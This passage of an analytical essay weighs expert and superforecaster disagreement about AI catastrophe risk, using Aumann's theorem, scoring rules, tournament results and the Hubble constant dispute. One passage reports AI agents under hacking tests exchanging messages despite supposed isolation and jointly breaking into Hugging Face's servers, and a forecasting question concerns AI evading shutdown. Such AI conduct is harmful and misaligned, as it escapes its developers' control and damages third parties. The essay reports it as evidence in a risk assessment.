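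A natural objection is that Ann is assuming she is right about the related issues. Perhaps she should treat them all as one large question and set aside her views on the whole cluster. Elga replies that so little of her outlook would then be left that there would be no fact about how reliable she thought Beth was. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but she would have set aside her view of whether mathematical ability helps with ethics. In a disagreement this deep, Ann has no neutral position from which to rate Beth.

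Disputes about AI risk are probably less entangled than that. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides gave almost the same probability that AI would do most mental work by 2100, and both valued accurate forecasting. Elga accepts that people with this much common ground may have to give each other's opinions significant weight.

The two sides also have some information about each other that doesn't depend on the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to spend more time on each question and were more likely to finish tasks by the deadline, which suggests they were more conscientious, while the concerned participants were more likely to be specialists. Conscientiousness and expertise are both relevant to accuracy, but nobody knows how to weigh them against each other for a question like this.

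### Aumann's theorem

Under strict conditions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree at all. This is the result that Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved. A posterior is a person's credence after she has taken her evidence into account. For two people and any event A, the theorem requires that:

- They have the same prior probabilities.
- Each has updated by Bayes' rule on true information.
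- Their posteriors for A are common knowledge. Both know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.
- It is also common knowledge that the first two conditions hold.

Their posteriors for A are then equal. They don't need to have the same evidence or to tell each other what it is.

A small example shows why common knowledge matters. A host draws one of four balls, numbered 1 to 4 and equally likely to be drawn. Ines and Omar each estimate the probability that the number is 1 or 4. The host tells Ines only whether the number is above 2, and tells Omar only whether it is 4. Both know these rules. The ball drawn is number 1.

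- Ines knows that the ball is 1 or 2, so her posterior is 1/2.
- Omar knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his posterior is 1/3.

Each can work out the other's figure. Ines knows that the ball isn't 4, so Omar's figure must be 1/3. Omar knows that Ines's figure is 1/2, because each half contains exactly one of the winning numbers. They can still disagree, because the figures aren't common knowledge. As far as Omar knows, the ball might be 3. If it were, Ines would know only that it was 3 or 4, so she couldn't tell whether Omar's figure was 1/3 or 1.

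Now Omar announces his 1/3. If Ines had heard "upper half", she would conclude that the ball was 3 and drop to 0. She announces that she is still at 1/2, so Omar learns that the ball is in the lower half and moves to 1/2. They now agree on 1/2 rather than the midpoint of 5/12, although neither has revealed what the host said.

The proof of the theorem is short. Let M be the smallest set of possibilities that Ines and Omar commonly know to contain the truth, which by the end is {1, 2}. M is made up of the different things that Ines might have learned. If it is common knowledge that her posterior is q, each of those things would give A a probability of q, so M as a whole does too. The same reasoning applies to Omar and his posterior r:

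P(A | M) = q and P(A | M) = r, so q = r

The last step works only if P is the same for both people. Suppose Omar suspects the host of avoiding ball 1, so he initially gives it a 10% chance and each of the others 30%. Once both know that the ball is 1 or 2, Ines gives ball 1 a 50% chance and Omar gives it 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. They could repeat these figures to each other forever without either changing their estimate.

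If the researcher and the sceptic still disagree after comparing figures, at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. One of them may doubt the other's sincerity or have updated badly, or their priors may differ. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies identical priors as the most problematic assumption in applying the theorem to real disputes. Later results show that if priors are nearly the same, or posteriors are nearly common knowledge, then posteriors must be close. A gap of 20 percentage points therefore suggests that some condition is far from being met.

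Bad updating is an error, but having a different prior is an error only if the evidence and good reasoning require one particular prior, which permissivists deny. Aumann assumes a common prior without arguing that people ought to have one, so his theorem can't show whether the researcher or the sceptic is mistaken.

### Whether people disagree honestly

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are less willing to excuse people for having different priors. Econlib (2015) quotes them explaining that another person's opinion should matter so much because it sums up everything she knows. It should therefore remove any disagreement that comes only from different information. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson attribute typical disagreements to random influences on people's beliefs and to priors that favour each person's own reasoning over that of others. But people seem to disapprove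 of such self-favouring priors when they criticise someone else. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break standards of reasoning they expect others to keep.

Some participants in the debate about AI risk assume that they reason better than their opponents. A researcher does this if she says that superforecasters are too attached to the status quo but never asks whether she is too attached to her own theories.

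But a prior can favour a method without favouring the person who uses it. The sceptic may distrust every long chain of reasoning about the future, including her own. The researcher may think that anyone who relies on past base rates will underestimate a new technology, and may have lowered her opinion of colleagues who do. They disagree without giving themselves special treatment, and each could check this by asking whether she would have found an argument equally convincing if it had come from the other side. "Dishonest" is also a strong word for someone who overrates her own judgement without noticing, though Cowen and Hanson could answer that people who are quick to notice this fault in others should look for it in themselves.

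### More than one middle

Suppose that the researcher and the sceptic do decide to meet in the middle. Kelly assumes that equal weight means the ordinary average, so an agnostic who gives the existence of God 50% and an atheist who gives it 10% should both move to 30%. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. But they could also average on the scale of odds, using the geometric mean:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

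If they settle on 10%, the researcher has halved her estimate and the sceptic has multiplied hers by more than 80. If they settle on 1.7%, each has changed her odds by a factor of about 14, but the researcher has lowered her estimate by 18 percentage points and the sceptic has raised hers by less than 2. Either result can look like a fair compromise to one of them while the other feels she has conceded too much.

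Each method has something in its favour. The ordinary average is right if exactly one of the two figures is correct and each is equally likely to be, as with the doctor earlier whose patient had one of two infections. The geometric mean of odds fits better with Bayes' rule. Suppose that both people learn something with a Bayes factor of 10. They can update first and then combine their figures, or combine first and then update:

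| Method | Combined figure now | Update, then combine | Combine, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 36% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 15% | 15% |

With the ordinary average, the answer depends on whether they talked before or after the news arrived, which seems irrelevant to the risk.

The choice of scale also affects which group looks more stubborn. In percentage points, the concerned group's median in the 2023 collaboration moved 20% of the way to the sceptics' starting position, while the sceptics' median moved less than 0.1% of the way to the concerned group's. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the concerned group moved 5% of the way and the sceptics 3%. Neither pair of figures measures how much the groups deferred to each other, since many participants changed their estimates for unrelated reasons.

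The result also depends on how many people are on each side. If a newcomer gives equal weight to nine estimates of 0.12% and one of 20%, the ordinary average is 2.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%. The collaboration's organisers chose to recruit equal numbers for each side, so the average of all participants' estimates is little guide to expert opinion.

Elga points out that the equal weight view doesn't always mean averaging. On this view, a person should set aside her own reasoning about a catastrophe and ask how probable it would be if someone like her arrived at 20% and someone like the sceptic arrived at 0.12%. Weather forecasters could answer such a question by looking up how often it rained when one of them said 55% and the other said 45%. There are no records of pairs of forecasts about AI catastrophes, so she can answer only by making another judgement.

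People with extreme estimates have an extra reason to revise them. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, if many people estimate the same quantity and make random errors, the highest estimate will tend to be too high, and the excess grows with the size of the group. By the same reasoning, the lowest estimate will tend to be too low. Someone who puts the risk at 70% and someone who puts it at one in five million could both take this as a reason to suspect error, even if they can't find a flaw in their own arguments. But this reasoning applies only if there is a correct figure.

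### Explaining why the other side is wrong

People often avoid conceding anything to their opponents by explaining why those opponents would hold their opinion whether or not it was true. Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, which is evidence of acid only because its colour depends on whether acid is present. If a safety researcher would put the risk at 20% however safe AI was, her estimate has a Bayes factor of 1 and nobody should change their mind because of it. But an explanation of this kind can at most show that an opinion isn't evidence, so her estimate doesn't count against the danger either.

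Most of the common explanations apply to both sides:

| Explanation | Applied to the concerned | Applied to the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Selection into the field | People who are already worried take up safety research | People who think AI is safe are more willing to build it, and short-term forecasting may reward people who expect little change |
| Social influence | Many belong to the same movement and read the same writers | They also listen to colleagues, and may not want to look gullible |
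| Financial interest | Their grants and salaries depend on the danger being real | Companies and shareholders lose money if alarm leads to restrictions |
| Attitude to change | Dramatic stories attract them | Status quo bias leads them to expect the world to stay much as it is |
| Attitude to theory | They trust long arguments too much | They distrust long arguments too much |

Selection can make a view far more common in a field than among the people who have considered it. Suppose 10,000 people read the case for AI risk and 5% of them are alarmed. Half of the alarmed take up safety research, and so do 1% of the rest. The field then has 250 alarmed members and 95 others, so 72% of its members are alarmed, compared with 5% of readers. This happens whether the alarmed readers are right or wrong. An outsider should therefore not be impressed that most safety researchers are worried, but has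 no reason to think them mistaken. The same reasoning applies to engineers who build AI because they think it is safe.

Financial interest gives less consistent predictions. Evan Hubinger and Marcus Williams work for companies that make money from AI, yet both gave high estimates. A sceptic could reply that alarming claims advertise how powerful the product is, or that people whose job is to prevent a disaster have a stake in the disaster being likely. If the same motive can explain both high and low estimates, it doesn't help much in deciding which to discount.

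One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration gave a sceptical explanation of the disagreement, based on motives. The reader wrote that AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, and that stories of apocalypse and salvation give people an almost religious sense of meaning. Superforecasters, the reader argued, would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. The reader accepted that superforecasters may have biases too, but thought the two cases were far from symmetric.

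They may be more symmetric than that. A superforecaster has a reputation for calm judgement to protect, and seeing through a panic can be as flattering as foreseeing a disaster. The same reader also wondered whether people on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI discuss it, had become too optimistic about what argument can achieve because they often reach agreement there. The reader admitted that the agreement might simply come from having similar personalities. Superforecasters who share training and working methods could reinforce one another's opinions in the same way.

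Another reader suggested a fairer test of the explanations about theory, which is whether people concerned about AI risk also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to, but if they trust them on most subjects, they may be wrong without being biased. The 2022 tournament found that people's estimates for AI were linked to their estimates for other dangers. This is indirect evidence that neither side treats AI as a special case, but it doesn't show whose general outlook is more accurate.

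Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, attribute the disagreement to the immaturity of the field. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* (If Anyone Builds It), they compare AI to alchemy, because companies train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work inside. They argue that experts in a mature field wouldn't disagree this much about a machine. They estimate that roughly all Manhattan Project scientists would have called thermonuclear war a serious danger. By contrast, of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are outspoken about the danger, while Yann LeCun dismisses it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that readers should judge the arguments for themselves and treat any explanation of the disagreement as an afterthought.

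This explanation doesn't accuse anyone of bias, and it applies to both sides. If the field is too immature for its experts to know that AI is safe, they may also know too little to be confident that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't establish their conclusion, but they could say that an engineer's ignorance is more dangerous than a critic's, because people who don't understand a powerful machine are more likely to build one that goes wrong. That is a good reason to worry if a small mistake in an AI system would be fatal and impossible to correct. Many sceptics think people would notice such mistakes and fix them, as they have with other technologies they understood poorly at first.

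## What outcomes and track records can show

The outcome in 2100 will probably help very little in deciding whether the sceptic's 0.12% or the researcher's 20% was the better forecast of an AI catastrophe. People can usually settle other disagreements about forecasts by waiting to see what happens.

### One outcome, two forecasts

If there is no catastrophe, the sceptic will have given a probability of 99.88% to what happened, and the researcher 80%. If there is one, the sceptic will have given it 0.12%, and the researcher 20%. The Bayes factors are:

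- No catastrophe by 2100: 0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25 in favour of the sceptic's forecast.
- A catastrophe by 2100: 0.20 / 0.0012 ≈ 167 in favour of the researcher's forecast.

Suppose a historian in 2101 initially considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right. A safe century would raise her confidence in the sceptic's forecast from 50% to about 56%. She would need about 21 safe centuries, each with an independent risk, for the evidence to favour it by a factor of 100. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but there might be no historians left to assess it. The medians from the 2022 tournament are even harder to tell apart. A safe century would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

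High forecasts with close deadlines are easier to test. Marcus Williams gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If three years passed with no regulation, slowdown or extinction, that outcome would have been about 3.3 times as likely under a forecast near zero as under his. For Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10% within a decade, a decade without extinction would give a ratio of only 1.1.

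The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, deals with vague predictions by defining the outcome precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this method is not entirely satisfactory for testing a prediction that everyone will die. Smaller losses of life or money are easier to observe, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from them.

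### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For N questions, it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average to a score of about 0.047. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025 on a set of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare people with AI models.

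The score encourages honesty. If the researcher believes the risk is 20% and reports 20%, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports zero, she expects 0.20, which is worse. But this only works if somebody will calculate the score whatever happens. If nobody will be there to do so after a catastrophe, only the score for a safe century can count, and reporting zero then gives a better score than reporting 20%. A prize payable in 2100 would therefore reward her for reporting zero even though she believes the risk is 20%.

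The Brier score is also a poor test of very small probabilities. If events happen with frequency f and a forecaster always gives them probability r, her expected score is worse than the best possible one by (r − f)². Giving 0.12% to events that happen 1% of the time worsens her score by only 0.00008, while giving 60% to events that happen half the time worsens it by 0.01, about 130 times as much. A forecaster could have an excellent score on ordinary questions while underestimating the probability of every rare disaster by a factor of eight.

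### How the tournament's forecasters did

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes new tournaments that combine strict scoring of short-term forecasts with experiments on long-term debates, which often stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. The 2022 tournament had a similar design. It included 172 questions, some with answers due within a few years, partly to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views about existential risk.

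The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

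Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
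| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the combined Bayes factor in favour of the experts' forecasts would be about 65. But all four could have happened because AI improved faster than most people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only between 2 and 4.

Superforecasters made up for this with more accurate forecasts on other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to develop faster than it did, but the climate experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the climate experts' was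 0.60 million. The AI experts and climate experts were different people, but both expected more change in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' when change was fast and less accurate when it was slow, so the overall tie between experts and superforecasters may partly reflect which questions the organisers chose.

Two simple formulas also did better than the typical individual forecaster. One predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

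The institute then compared the participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not tend to be more or less worried than the others.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only about 0.15. The accuracy scores also covered several subjects, so they are weak evidence on whether people who understand AI well are more worried about it.

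An earlier experiment suggests that the superforecasters' mistake about AI was not a one-off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

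### New forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

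In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the superforecasters gave about the same. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Superforecasters had also revised their views more than experts had. Nine months earlier, both groups had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups fell by about half.

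Within three weeks of the survey's opening, AI had almost reached a level the panel expected at the end of the year. The panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

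In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares such forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he reports his own errors and notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

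In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about progress to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The table adds the experts' estimates without either assumption, and those of four leading AI models, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

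| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models (median of four), no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. The sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. Most of a gap that large might therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how fast AI will improve by 2030.

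The panel also considered smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would do little to show which group forecasts better, because both expect it. The Bayes factor in favour of the superforecasters would be about 1.1.

Other experts gave much higher figures for the next few years, and those can be tested soon. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of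 at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The panel's experts implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 for their own kind of event, which was mostly milder. If nothing of the sort happened by then, that would favour the panel by a factor of more than 5. But the independence assumption is probably too strong, and people could argue about what counts as intangible harm.

### Where the 2030 cruxes stand

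The participants in the 2023 collaboration said in advance how certain events by 2030 would affect their estimates, so readers can check how recent events should have changed their views. These are the groups' medians for four of the questions, where "risk" means the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
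|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI becomes skilled at forecasting | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Evidence of misalignment appears | 40% | 20% / 12% | 1% | 0.25% / 0.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |

The first event has probably happened. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, although mathematicians have not yet confirmed that proof. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Yet the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues collected imply that this result should hardly affect the dispute. It would raise the median sceptic's risk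 estimate from about 0.10% to 0.12% and, if anything, slightly lower the concerned group's estimate. The sceptics had also thought the result more likely than the concerned group did.

The second event has probably happened too, or nearly happened. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. By the groups' own figures, the sceptics should now put the risk at about 0.20% and the concerned at about 26%, a slightly wider gap in percentage points than before.

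The last question in the table matters most to the sceptics, and no evaluator appears to have answered yes to it. The 2026 event that came closest to a yes was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Harford suggests that the attack may explain some of the recent attention to p(doom).

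This was a real incident, the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for. But an attack by agents running on their developer's computers doesn't show that they could copy themselves elsewhere, pay for their own computing and survive attempts to switch them off. The question's wording is also ambiguous. A system that pays several cloud companies to run copies of it might count as able to evade shutdown. On a stricter reading, it would have to break into secure computing centres and keep running there, which is much harder.

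If evaluators gave a positive answer, the ratio of the two groups' odds would fall from about 210 at the end of the project to 33. The answer would also be evidence about who understands AI better, since the concerned had thought it 25 times as likely as the sceptics had. If 2030 passes without such a finding, the evidence will favour the sceptics by a factor of only 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3. The main question has the same imbalance, because people who give something a 1% chance gain little credit when it doesn't happen.

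Dangerous capabilities have sometimes arrived earlier than specialists expected. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had already crossed a threshold relevant to biological weapons. Most of the experts in one of its studies hadn't expected this before 2030. Other events have narrowly missed a forecast's official criteria. The median member of the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute didn't count the order because Anthropic had already released the models.

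It is hard to tell whether the two camps have changed their estimates. The institute doesn't appear to have published new figures from the 22 participants. In the concerned camp, the forecasting group AI Futures wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its expected dates for advanced AI had become only slightly earlier. Those dates are a forecast of capabilities, so they don't show whether the group now thinks catastrophe is more or less likely.

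Superforecasters now expect more from AI than they did, and their earlier answers suggest that this should raise their estimates of the risk. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that in 2022 they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when told to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their median of 0.38% gives about 1.5%. In 2026 they gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). Multiplying the two gives a 0.6% risk from AGI that arrives by 2047, which is already more than their whole estimate in 2022. The calculation is rough, since the two groups of superforecasters and the definitions of AGI weren't the same. It suggests a moderate increase that would still leave their estimate far below the concerned group's 20%.

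### Whether short-term accuracy carries over to 2100

The superforecasters' answers also show one way a near-term record can matter for forecasts about 2100. People base their estimates of AI risk partly on how fast they expect AI to improve. Someone who was badly wrong about the speed should correct that part of the estimate and recalculate the rest, even if she doesn't think forecasting is a general skill.

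Superforecasters may also have a habit of underestimating AI, since they underestimated its performance on benchmarks in Steinhardt's experiment, the 2022 tournament and Todd's comparison. Sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption has repeatedly led people to underestimate AI, sceptics have less reason to rely on it when they estimate how soon AI could displace humans.

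The sceptics can answer that they already expected powerful AI, with a median probability of 90% by 2100, so its arrival sooner than expected weakens their case less than it seems to. They disagreed with the concerned mainly about what happens afterwards, and a score on a mathematics test doesn't settle that. The lack of large effects on GDP or employment might even support the view that the world absorbs new technology slowly, though the effects could also be still to come.

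Skill at one kind of question also may not carry over to another. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournaments use clear-cut questions, which don't resemble messier real situations, and that superforecasters are a small minority selected because they did well in tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in a new introduction that the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. Even so, Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and calls it extremely valuable.

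Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. If success on traditional questions were enough, people should perhaps take the models' 12.3% for 2100 more seriously than the experts' 5%. But the four models whose forecasts the institute combines gave figures from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050. All four are among the most capable models available, so general ability evidently doesn't lead to a single answer.

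Even if forecasters' track records carried over completely to AI risk, they could only help people choose among the estimates already given. Suppose an outsider is equally inclined to trust the 2022 experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. She starts with the average, about 1.7%. If she treats the four AI results as a single surprise with a Bayes factor of 3, her trust in the experts rises to 75% and her estimate to 2.3%. If she uses the full factor of 65, her estimate rises to just under 3%. That is less than double her starting estimate, and it could not exceed 3% however well the experts had done. Comparing the two groups' records also can't show whether both are wrong about the risk.

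More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate about the first few years are also accurate over five to eight years, and whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views about existential risk. If accuracy doesn't last that long, there will be little reason to use it to choose between estimates for 2100. Even if it does, the institute considers it an open question how much weight that accuracy should have for a forecast that runs seventy years further.

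## How to tell error from indeterminacy

A forecaster's record can't show whether a question has a single correct answer. Two older disputes are more helpful, one from astronomy in which both sides turned out to be wrong, and one from probability theory in which perhaps nobody was wrong.

### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the speed of galaxies moving away from us increases with their distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). Astronomers can measure the speeds from the galaxies' light, but they have to work out the distances in stages. They use geometry to measure the distances to nearby stars, then use those stars to calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose true brightness can be worked out from their pulsation period. They then use Cepheids in nearby galaxies to calibrate brighter objects, which they can see much further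 away. A mistake at one stage affects every later distance.

In 1975 Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann put the Hubble constant at 55 ± 5. A few years later Gérard de Vaucouleurs put it at about 100 ± 10, so the first range ended at 60 and the second began at 90. In the Center for Astrophysics' *The Hubble Constant*, the astronomer John Huchra recalls that young researchers who tried to settle the dispute came out battered. When astronomers met in 1985 to plan observations with the future Hubble Space Telescope, the older and younger generations couldn't agree on a joint proposal.

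A team of thirteen, including Huchra, went ahead. Their project eventually observed Cepheids in 18 galaxies and used them to calibrate several other methods. *The Cepheid Extragalactic Distance Scale* (2023) gives the final result as 72, with a statistical uncertainty of 3 and a systematic uncertainty of 7. Sandage and Tammann's figure was too low by more than three times their stated margin of error, and de Vaucouleurs's was too high by almost three times his.

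De Vaucouleurs's main mistakes are fairly clear. Tammann, in *The Ups and Downs of the Hubble Constant*, blames him for using distances to nearby galaxies that were too short and for ignoring selection effects. Tammann was not neutral, but the second problem is well understood. A survey of the sky includes only objects bright enough to detect, so the most distant objects it includes are unusually luminous. If an astronomer assumes that such a galaxy is average when it is four times as luminous, she will place it at half its true distance and get twice the correct Hubble constant. This error should grow with distance, and Sandage and Tammann pointed out in *The evidence for the long distance scale* that de Vaucouleurs's values for the constant rose for more distant galaxies.

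It is harder to say why Sandage and Tammann's 1975 figure was too low. They relied partly on the brightest stars in each galaxy and the sizes of its glowing gas clouds, which astronomers no longer consider good guides to distance. Critics found more specific faults in the values Sandage's group later got from exploding stars. *The HST Key Project on the Extragalactic Distance Scale XXV* objects that the group did not correct for how quickly each explosion fades. *Cepheid Calibrations from the Hubble Space Telescope* attributes much of the remaining difference between the teams to poor data, such as brightness measurements from old photographs.

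A low constant also seemed to fit the ages of the oldest stars. A faster expansion implies a younger universe, and in the 1980s the oldest known stars appeared to be about 16 billion years old. Under the simple models of the time, a constant of 100 would have made the universe less than 10 billion years old, whereas 50 left enough time for the stars. But astronomers later lowered their estimate of the stars' ages to about 12.5 billion years and discovered that the expansion is accelerating. With the acceleration included, a constant of 72 gives a universe about 13.7 billion years old, which is older than the stars.

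Both camps also claimed too much precision. In 1958 Sandage estimated 75 and, according to Tully's *The Hubble Constant* (2023), thought the true value lay between 50 and 100. That range contains 72, but his later, narrower one doesn't. Huchra's team listed the possible errors in earlier measurements and found that a disagreement of almost a factor of two was about what one should expect.

Better data didn't win over the leaders of the two camps. De Vaucouleurs defended a value near 100 until his last paper on the subject, in 1985. Sandage still got 55 ± 3 from one method in 1999, and his group's final figure was 62.3 ± 5.2, according to the memoir *Allan R. Sandage, 18 June 1926* (2011). Today's dispute is much smaller. Tully gives 73–75 as the best values from the chain of distances, while the faint radiation left over from the early universe implies 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends on the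 standard model of cosmology, so the mistake may be in that model rather than in the measurements.

### Bertrand's paradox

In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked a question that looks much simpler. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If you pick a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random, how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

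If the circle has radius R, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²), and the triangle's side has length √3 × R. The chord is therefore longer whenever d is less than R/2. The probability depends on how one draws the chord:

- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
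- Choose a random distance from the centre, between 0 and R, and draw a chord at that distance. Half of these distances are less than R/2, so the probability is 1/2.
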